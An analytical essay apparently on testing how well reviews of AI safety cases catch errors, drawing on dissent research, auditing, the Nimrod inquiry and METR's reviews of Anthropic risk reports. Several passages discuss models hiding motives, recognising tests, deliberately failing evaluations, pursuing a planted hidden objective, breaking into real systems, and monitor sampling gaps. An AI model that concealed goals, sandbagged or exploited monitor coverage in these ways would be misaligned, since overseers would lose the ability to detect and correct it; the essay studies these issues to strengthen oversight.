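The method can also help experts estimate numbers. People who see a figure before making an estimate tend to give an estimate close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against such a figure gave estimates further from it. A draft report with "risk: very low" on its first page can anchor reviewers in a similar way.

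The evidence closest to a management review comes from auditing. Koonce (1990), in *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, showed auditors an unusual change in a company's gross margin and a possible cause other than an accounting error. Auditors who explained in writing why this cause might be right came to believe in it more, while those who explained in writing why it might be wrong came to believe in it less.

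In the payroll example, the manager might blame the $1.4m gap on overtime. A reviewer who writes a paragraph about the busy autumn will find this excuse more convincing, even though the paragraph adds no evidence. Having to argue against the excuse might lead the reviewer to check the arithmetic first. Staff who earn $90,000 for 2,000 hours cost $45 an hour, or $67.50 at time and a half, so overtime could account for the gap only if the 400 employees worked an average of 52 extra hours each, which the reviewer can check in the overtime records.

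The order of the two tasks may matter. What auditors wrote second appeared to influence them more, the opposite of what Koonce expected. Auditors who write the counter-explanation first may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong cause, although Koonce said that this needed replication. Auditors also found it significantly harder to start with the counter-explanation. Both results favour letting a safety team make its case first and requiring the objection afterwards, close to the decision.

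An important limit of these experiments is that Koonce measured how far auditors' beliefs moved, and an auditor who comes to doubt a true explanation has become less accurate. Some extra doubt is worth having when wrongly clearing a model is much worse than wrongly restricting it, but a committee that doubts everything equally hasn't learned which models are dangerous.

The effort behind the objection probably matters too. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes an investment firm whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist interviewed in the article, thinks this comes close to replicating real dissent. Her favorable opinion is about one firm's practice and isn't based on a comparison group.

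### Appointed critics and real dissenters

Nemeth is much less enthusiastic about devil's advocates, people a group appoints to argue against its preferred view. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two experiments that compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters.

In the earlier experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and communicated through computers. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had scripted the messages that seemed to come from the others. In some groups, a supposed member used the same arguments for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request.

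Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position, so devil's advocacy seemed to strengthen the belief it was supposed to challenge.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked at people's solutions as well as their thoughts. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. There were three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three, which did not differ significantly from one another.

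The result for the sincere advocate is surprising because that person argued for the same position in the same words as the real dissenter, and everyone knew the belief was genuine. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue for it. Nemeth suggests people respond differently to someone playing a role, partly because they can't persuade a role-player to change position.

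Other research is more favorable to appointed critics. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied whether groups of three, dividing money between two options over several decisions, would escalate by putting more money into a losing choice. Escalation fell in groups whose members started with different preferences and also appointed a devil's advocate.

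These findings conflict partly because the researchers compared different things. An appointed critic can be better than no critic, as Schwenk found, and worse than a sincere one, as Nemeth and colleagues found. But the thoughts in the compensation experiment suggest that an appointed critic can also make people more entrenched, which is hard to reconcile with better judgment. The experiments also measured different outcomes. None counted the mistakes a group found, and thinking of many solutions to a management problem is a different task from finding a mistake in a safety case.

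A developer can find out who already disagrees by having committee members record their ratings before they meet. The member with the lowest rating is the natural person to write the objection. The developer should not call that person a devil's advocate, because the title alone removed the benefit in the 2001 experiment. If nobody on the committee has serious doubts, an outside critic with a record of disagreeing would be a better choice than a colleague who has to pretend.

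The Catholic Church made a similar change. It created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints and abolished it in 1983. According to Spirituality & Health, when the Church later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, her fiercest critic, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and judged it irrelevant.

Sincere dissent also has drawbacks. De Dreu and Weingart report that disagreement before a discussion seems to improve a group's decisions, but that the benefit quickly breaks down as the conflict intensifies. If a researcher has objected to the last four releases, colleagues may no longer read the fifth objection with much care.

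### A matrix of rival explanations

Intelligence agencies have tried to use a procedure to get the benefits of dissent. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list every possible explanation across the top of a table and every item of evidence down the side. They mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation, then choose the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop them from collecting support for an explanation they already favour.

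Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this method on 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation. A randomly chosen half had a half-day of training in the method and used it, while the others worked as they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke, and what share of each tribe fitted each one. They were also told each tribe's share of the population (the base rate).

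| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method made analysts more thorough but hardly more accurate. It has no step for including base rates, which helps to explain why. The four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population, and after all the evidence their probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Dividing each final probability by its base rate gives about 1.6, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.7, so on the evidence alone the smallest tribe looked about as likely as the correct one. An analyst needed the population figures to tell the two apart.

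Analysts also departed from the method. Only five of the 25 judged the tribes solely by the evidence against them, as it requires. Nine reached a final conclusion that was inconsistent with their own analysis, but none of the 16 untrained analysts whom Dhami and colleagues could check for this did so. Half a day of training may be too little, and a puzzle that supplies every probability is tidier than real intelligence work. But the method is standard, and Dhami and colleagues found very little earlier research on whether it works. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* describes a "goodness heuristic", in which an organisation adopts a technique because it seems like a good idea and never tests it rigorously.

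AI reviewers who fill in a table of objections could make the same mistake about base rates. Suppose the last four models each gained about 5 points on a laboratory test, and a new one gains 20. A reviewer checking whether each piece of evidence is consistent with "the model is safe" may forget that a 20-point jump is unusual. The committee should therefore write down, beside any list of arguments, how likely it thought the danger was before the tests and why.

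### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or unsupported. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases, makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

That claim rests on two others. One is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Together they make an "inability" argument, that the system is safe because it can't do the harm.

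A challenger might dispute the claim about conventional attacks by writing, "The testers used general-purpose tools, but a criminal group would build better ones." The developer can investigate this objection by giving the model specialised tools and repeating the tests. If the model still gives attackers no useful help, the developer has refuted the defeater and keeps it in the safety case alongside the new results.

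If the model does help attackers, the challenger was right and the developer has to change the system or the argument. The developer might retrain the model, or keep it and rely on a filter. If it relies on a filter, it can no longer claim that the system is safe "even without safeguards" and has to write a different safety case, about whether the filter will withstand attacks.

Some doubts remain after every practical test. For example, an attacker might have a hacking tool that no tester has seen. The developer can accept this as a residual doubt if it explains why the remaining risk is small enough. Without that explanation and the name of the person who accepted the doubt, it is hard to tell whether the doubt was accepted or ignored.

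Barrett and colleagues also suggest that developers prioritize defeaters by how much each would lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be correct and how much work it would take to resolve. For example, suppose a defeater has a 30% chance of being correct and would lower confidence by 45 points if it is. The expected reduction is 13.5 points, or 1.35 points per day of work if it takes ten days to investigate. A defeater that has a 5% chance of being correct, would lower confidence by 5 points and takes one day to investigate has an expected reduction of only 0.25 points per day, so it can wait.

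This is a sensible way to use a small team's time, but it pushes doubts that take a lot of work to resolve towards the end of the schedule, when the release date is near and people most want to call them residual. A developer should decide in advance which doubts it must resolve.

People are badly placed to find the defeaters of a safety case they wrote. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to have blind spots about their own systems, and recommend both internal and external challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. A writer who also supplies the objections can choose ones that are easy to answer, and the resulting list of refuted defeaters could look impressive while omitting the one that mattered.

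### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows what can happen when the writers of a safety case expect it to succeed. On September 2, 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe next to a fuel tank. The danger had been part of the design for decades, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

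The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the flaw, but that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined it. The aircraft had flown for about 30 years, so the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork.

The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If a design flaw destroys one aircraft every 50 years on average, the chance of no loss in any 30 years is about 0.98³⁰, or 55%. A reviewer who started by assuming the Nimrod had such a flaw would have seen that a clean record was still more likely than not, and would have looked for evidence that could distinguish a safe aircraft from an unsafe one that had not yet failed.

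The safety case did contain a list of hazards, much like a list of defeaters. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company had not made this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, indicated that it was satisfied without reading the company's reports. So despite the hazard list and the outside reviewer, nobody had the duty to stop the sign-off while hazards remained open.

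Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change the attitude of the people who write them. This might help a little, but Lord and colleagues' results suggest people need a specific task more than a reminder. A rule that the customer may not accept the work while any fire hazard is open would have been harder to overlook than a new name.

### What METR disputed

Bowman and colleagues published two reviews with Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by misaligned models, one by an internal team and one by METR.

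According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic relied on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

METR's main objection was to the word "complex". Anthropic had argued that a model with a secret motive would have to devise a way to hide it without ever writing the plan down in its reasoning, which was very unlikely. METR replied that hiding a motive might be simple, because training could teach a model to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning by habit, without any plan. A model might also learn to recognise a test and behave well during it. METR didn't dispute Anthropic's observations, but it thought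 a model with bad goals could have produced much the same ones. It still agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

METR's questions also uncovered a factual error. Training that rewards or punishes what a model writes in its reasoning can teach the model to write reasoning that only looks innocent. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had also planned to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

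An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original ones than the drop in the totals shows. One remaining issue was that readers couldn't tell which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Anthropic could have fixed this by listing which errors would be material to its own argument.

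METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR rated its agreement with this claim as "uncertain", because the model might have recognised that Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial and because other testing had revealed bad behaviour that the assessment missed. METR also found little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own, apart from the staff survey it had already criticised.

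METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible" and rated no issue critical. As with its review of automated research, it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use.

One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had left out an assumption. Anthropic had listed the claims that had to stay true for its conclusion to cover future models. METR wanted it to add that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's, because such use could give Claude more opportunities for sabotage at that developer. The objection was still open after Anthropic revised its report.

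### How METR closed its objections

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25, 2026, received a revised report on March 3, and then removed two significant and six minor issues. METR published the list of removed issues, which is good practice, but it mostly doesn't explain how the revisions resolved them. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic gave no reasoning for its claim that poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary data. Readers have to compare the two versions of the report to find out whether Anthropic supplied the reasoning or deleted the claim.

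METR withdrew other objections after private conversations. For example, it had asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR withdrew this objection after Anthropic gave it information about the cause, but METR's review doesn't include that information, so outsiders have to trust that it answered the objection.

In one test, Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the report's other experiments. If a committee had closed the question and recorded only that the true score was lower, its record would have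 omitted the added doubt about the other experiments.

METR (2026) recommends that people read its review of the original February version, not the updated one. That is the right choice for judging the developer's review process, because a report that is sound only after an outsider has corrected it is little evidence of what the developer's staff would have caught themselves.

### Anthropic's rules for objections

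Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to seek "comprehensive internal feedback" on each risk report, with a focus on flaws in the method, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback with the report before they decide whether the report is adequate. They then share the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

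This ensures that the decision-makers will see the objections, but it doesn't require anybody to answer them. Anthropic "may" use the feedback to improve the report, and the two executives could read a serious objection and approve the report without recording why they rejected it.

External reviewers have to address four subjects:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
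- how strong its reasoning and analysis are
- whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim, and why
- what else would reduce the risks

They also judge the company's redactions, including whether any of the hidden material matters to their disagreements. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and reasons to be candid. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. They may publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information. This is an improvement on METR's 2026 sabotage review, for which Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. (It didn't use the veto, although METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less.)

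Anthropic has to obtain an external review only if it has concluded that a model covered by a report crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits information an outside researcher would need. Being unable to rule out that the model crosses the threshold doesn't trigger the requirement. The trust can also request a review at any time. Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August 2026 report and thought it should at least do so next time. METR and others later reviewed sections of that report anyway.

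A bigger weakness is that the external reviewers' objections can arrive after the decision they concern. Once the two executives have approved the report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the trust. The external reviewers are sent it within a week of that and then have 30 days to review it. The policy doesn't specify what Anthropic must do if they disagree. The company says it will try to complete external reviews before the board's own review and may later require this.

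### Making the requirement testable

A developer could satisfy a rule to "consider counter-arguments" with one sentence that nobody believes. A stronger rule would require the file to state who wrote each objection, what evidence would answer it, who may close it, and what happens if it stays open, so that an outsider can check whether the developer complied. The developer should record all four before anyone sees that evidence.

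For the model whose copies the testers never let work together, the entry might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Objection | Several copies that divided up the work could help a novice much more than one copy could. |
| Writer | The outside biologist who gave the lowest rating before the committee met |
| Evidence that would answer it | Five copies working together score below 70% on the laboratory questions, after a separate team has spent 50 hours improving the setup. The last 10 of those hours add no more than 2 points. |
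| Who may close it | The biologist. If the biologist and the developer disagree, a second outside reviewer decides. |
| If it is open on the day of the sign-off | The committee records "not ruled out" and applies the stronger protection. |

The writer should have sincere doubts and nothing to gain from the release. The safety team shouldn't decide when to close an objection, even though it understands the tests best, because it is the team being challenged. The biologist shouldn't have complete control either, because a stubborn critic could block every release, so the evidence requirement applies to both sides. If the five copies score 66% and the team has stopped making progress, the biologist has to close the objection or persuade the second reviewer that something went wrong with the test.

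Suppose instead that the copies score 68% but gained 5 points in the last 10 hours. A committee whose only condition was a score below 70% would probably sign. The objection stays open under this entry, because another 10 hours might well have taken the copies past 70%.

Some objections can't be answered. A critic might write that the model could be hiding all its dangerous abilities so well that no test would ever reveal them. If every such doubt blocked sign-off, the committee would never clear anything. The committee can ask the critic for a narrower objection that testers can investigate, such as "the model recognises these tests and deliberately fails them". It then records any remaining doubt in the file, with the reason for accepting it, the name of the person who accepted it and the date the acceptance expires.

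The developer should keep closed objections in the file and record whether each one was closed by new evidence, a changed claim, a changed system, private information or acceptance of the risk. If the developer closed 30 objections before a release, 25 of them by deleting the disputed sentence, its board would know from this record that the report had become easier to defend but the evidence had barely improved.

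## Measuring which errors a review would catch

A record of closed objections covers only the errors that somebody raised. To estimate how many errors nobody noticed, the board can give reviewers a file whose errors it already knows. The payroll review's precision was an amount of money because payroll errors are measured in dollars. An error such as "the testers examined the wrong version of the model" has no dollar amount, but a developer can still count how often reviewers catch it.

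### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a flaw that somebody deliberately places in review material to test whether reviewers find it. For example, a person outside the committee might copy an old safety file and replace the final model's results with results from a version six weeks older. The reviewers then assess the copy like any other file. They earn credit only if they identify the flaw itself, since a vague criticism such as "the testing could be stronger" is true of almost any file.

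The errors need grades, because reviewers might catch every trivial one and miss the serious ones. METR's three grades would work. Suppose somebody plants 20 errors of each grade, with these results:

| Grade | Effect on the conclusion | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change it | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12% to 54% |
| Significant | Adds meaningful uncertainty | 13 of 20 (65%) | 41% to 85% |
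| Critical | Likely to change it | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68% to 99% |

The intervals are wide because 20 is a small sample. Reviewers who catch only 68% of critical errors would catch 18 or more out of 20 about one time in 40, and reviewers who catch 99% would catch 18 or fewer about one time in 60. The data can't rule out either rate with much confidence.

Review precision is the smallest error that a review would reliably catch, so the developer has to decide what "reliably" means. This review reliably catches critical errors if catching them at least two times in three is enough, but the developer hasn't shown that it catches errors of any severity 95% of the time.

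To show at least 95% detection with 95% confidence, reviewers must catch 59 seeded errors without a miss. If their true detection rate were 95%, the chance of catching all n errors would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). If reviewers miss one error, the test needs 93 seeded errors in total.

| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss |
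|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

Good reviewers often fail such a test. Someone who catches 98% of critical errors has only a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.98⁵⁹). The formula also assumes that each error is an independent trial. If one tired reviewer reads 59 errors in three long files, the result is much weaker evidence than 59 independent trials.

Precision is also harder to define here than in accounting, where a $5m payroll error is both more harmful and easier to notice than a $50,000 one. In a safety file, a mislabelled graph is obvious and harmless, while an omitted threat route can be critical even though nothing on the page shows that it is missing. Reviewers might therefore catch a smaller share of errors as severity rises, so developers should report detection rates by kind of error as well as by severity grade.

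For some reviews, a developer can calculate part of the precision from the design. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for harmful actions by its own AI agents. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor checks 25% of the potentially impactful actions that agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the monitor picks actions independently, the probability that it checks none of an agent's n harmful actions in the second group is 0.998ⁿ. The agent would have to take about 1,500 harmful actions before the monitor had a 95% chance of checking at least one, compared with 11 in the first group. Other monitors may flag the agent sooner, but detection would take longer if this monitor missed some of the harmful actions it checked.

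### False alarms

A reviewer who objects to every file will catch every seeded error. The test therefore has to include files without seeded errors, and somebody has to count the objections to those too.

Suppose a test has 20 files with a critical error and 20 clean ones. One reviewer objects to 18 of the flawed files and 2 of the clean ones, and a second reviewer objects to all 40. The second reviewer has the higher detection rate, 100% against 90%, but their objections don't help distinguish flawed files from clean ones. The first reviewer is nine times as likely to object to a flawed file as to a clean one.

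(A "clean" file may contain a real error that nobody planted. Somebody should check each objection before counting it as a false alarm.)

The two rates also show what detection rate a committee needs. Let e be the share of files in which a critical error hides a dangerous ability, m the share of those errors that reviewers miss, and f the share of clean files to which they object. If the committee signs whenever the reviewers don't object, the chance that a signed file hides a dangerous ability is

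em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

If e is 20% and both m and f are 10%, the chance is 2.7%. If the true detection rate is only 68%, the bottom of the interval, the chance rises to about 8%. Both are below the 9% limit calculated earlier for clearing a model. A committee with a 1% limit would need more than 95% detection, because 95% still leaves a chance of 1.4%. So passing the 59-error test could be more than a committee with the 9% limit needs, but not enough for one with the 1% limit.

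False alarms take up investigators' time, but reducing them can hide real problems. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 sequences of agent actions a week, so the company uses a second stage to filter what its monitors flag. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms. Suppose the monitors flag 9,250 harmless sequences and 10 harmful ones. The filter would leave 50 harmless sequences, which researchers could read in a week, but perhaps only 4 harmful ones. That may still be the right choice, because nobody could have read all 9,260. But a developer that tested only the first stage would greatly overestimate the whole system's detection rate.

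### What journal reviewers missed

Medical journals ask experts to look for flaws in research before publishing it, and two trials at the *British Medical Journal* measured how many flaws these experts find.

*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) describes an experiment that added eight weaknesses to a paper a journal had accepted. The more than 200 reviewers who returned reports mentioned about two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports improved detection. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that having a named person sign a review makes it more careful.

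Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent about 600 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between papers, some reviewers attended a workshop, some received a self-teaching package and some had no training. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a slight effect.

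The reviewers caught some errors much more often than others. They most often caught biased randomisation, in which the method of assigning patients to treatments favours one group. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Many reviewers who were willing to see a paper published had therefore missed a flaw that could invalidate its results.

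If each reviewer catches a quarter of the errors and reviewers miss errors independently, it would take 11 reviewers to catch 95% of them. In practice, the number would be higher, because the same errors are hard for nearly everyone. Safety reviewers might do better than journal reviewers, who are usually unpaid and give each paper a few hours. But the trials' reviewers were experts judging familiar kinds of studies, so a developer that assumes its own committee catches 90% of critical errors should have evidence for that. Neither trial included an unaltered paper, so they don't show how often the reviewers would have objected to sound work.

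### An AI model with a planted objective

Seeded errors can also test people who examine a model directly. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a goal it would not reveal.

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second system that scores its answers. In one study, researchers wrote documents describing fictional flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on them. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model learned the more general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and it also exploited flaws that the researchers had described but not trained it to exploit.

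Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using behavioural tests, searches of the training data and tools for interpreting the model's internal workings. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed.

Three successes out of four is 75%, but the interval runs from 19% to 99%, which is too wide to show much about how often such audits succeed. The difference in access between the teams is more useful. The fourth team's failure is a good reason to test reviewers with the same access they will have in a real review, although one failure can't prove that access was the cause. A committee that reads only a written safety case has even less access than the fourth team had.

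The planted objective may also have been unusually easy to find. The researchers created it with documents that described the scoring flaws, so a team could search the training data for those descriptions. If a model developed a bad objective by accident, its training data might not contain such documents.

### Planted errors and real ones

People can only plant errors they think of, so if the people who write the seeded errors share the reviewers' blind spots, the test will overstate how many errors the review would catch. Developers can reduce this problem by copying errors that outsiders have found in real files, including other companies' files, and by having another organisation write some of the rest. They should also plant omissions, for example by deleting the only test of a threat route and every reference to it.

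Reviewers are likely to look harder when they expect a test, and they may find errors more easily when errors are common. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools among other objects on a screen missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, but 30% when only one screen in a hundred did. Reading a safety file is a very different task, but reviewers who have approved the last 20 files may similarly stop expecting to find anything.

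A developer could therefore plant an occasional error in a real file without warning. A named person outside the committee would keep a sealed list of these errors and correct each one before the committee signs, because an error left in the file could lead to a wrong decision. This method is slow, since planting 59 errors would take about five years at two errors in each of six files a year. A sensible compromise is to use many practice files and a few unannounced errors, then compare the two detection rates.

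AI reviewers make large tests faster. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a draft section of the August risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes. Among other criticisms, it described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. At that speed, the model could review 59 altered drafts in about 24 hours, which would let Anthropic measure how often it catches a planted omission. The review began by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was judging an assessment of Claude models. Planted errors written by outsiders would help show how much this conflict affects the model's reviews.

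### Independent repeat reviews

A second team can review the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions. Researchers can then use the two teams' lists of errors to estimate how many errors both teams missed. As with kappa, agreement between the teams doesn't prove that either is right.

Suppose the first team finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second team's 10 errors work like seeded errors for the first team, which caught 8 of them, or 80%. If its 12 errors are 80% of the total, there are about 15. The teams found 14 different errors between them, so they probably missed about one. In general, the estimated total is

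(first team's errors × second team's errors) / errors found by both.

If only 4 errors had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and the teams would have missed about 12. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The estimate is usually too low because some errors are much easier to find than others. Both teams find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The calculation also leaves out any error that neither team could have found.

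In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, the employee found several new ones, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The lower severity is reassuring, but if a newcomer can find several weaknesses in three weeks, there are probably more.

A team repeating a review also has to choose its own evidence. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which the scan missed because it left out a set of records in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed those records in August while collecting material for METR. A second team rereading the same 141,000 records would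 also have missed the fourth incident, however carefully it worked.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. By the formula above, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that none remain. But the second search wasn't independent, since Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the search. It could have made the test stronger by asking outsiders to plant realistic fake incidents among the records.

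Outside reviewers also need enough access to disagree about facts. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues could test the reasoning in Anthropic's misalignment report but had no underlying records to compare the report with. For the November review of automated research, METR also had private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, and its access to private data makes that view a better check on Anthropic's judgment than a second opinion on the same text. It still doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold.

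### Looking back: eleven months without a filter

A developer can also go back to old sign-offs and identify errors the reviewers missed. These errors are realistic because they actually happened, but the developer learns only about those that have been discovered.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that corrected its previous one. Anthropic first released models with its biological-weapon filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside companies vetted the contractors, but many of those companies could not have screened out even the attackers in Anthropic's category for known weapons.

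The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached the people who might have noticed.

When Anthropic signed its February report, the gap had existed for nine months. The report's contents list includes real-time filters, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty as separate measures, but Anthropic now acknowledges that the report did not consider the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. In effect, Anthropic assumed when it signed that the filters covered everyone who could use the models. It has since changed its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", so at least part of that change came from a new fact rather than a new use of the words.

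This was one of the material errors listed earlier, a safeguard that was not running where reviewers assumed it was. Under the earlier criterion for a filter, staff send a forbidden question through every route on the day of the sign-off. That test would have exposed the gap in minutes, but only if the list of routes included the contractor platforms. Reviewers who forgot the platforms when writing the report would probably have left them off the list too. Taking the list from the servers' traffic logs would be safer.

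The Next Web describes how the failure stayed hidden but not how staff discovered it. An outside tip in April 2026 exposed a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work.

To find out whether anyone had used the gap to get help with a weapon, Anthropic then had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming contractors, whose job was to try to get harmful answers, and 62 from other contractors. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clear misuse.

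The search was weakest for red-teaming conversations, where an attacker would have had the best cover. Anthropic wrote that somebody planning an attack could probably have been hired for a red-teaming role. That person's questions would have looked like part of the job, and staff read only a sample of these conversations. If the 30 they read came from the 378, finding no misuse among them means that up to about 34 of the 378 (9%) could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

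The same conversations could also have tested the search. Red-teamers ask forbidden questions on purpose, so their conversations already contain seeded errors. If they had asked such questions in 420 conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged 378 of them, its detection rate would have been 90%.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it thinks making a weapon would take sustained help. Mowshowitz disagrees with part of this reasoning, because an attacker stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. Both worry more about what the gap implies. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist, and Mowshowitz notes that such mistakes tend to last a long time. For example, misconfigured filters let unwanted transcripts into the training data of several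 generations of Anthropic's models before anybody noticed.

Reviews of past work are most effective when done on a schedule. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident Anthropic had reported by then had gone unnoticed for about three months. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

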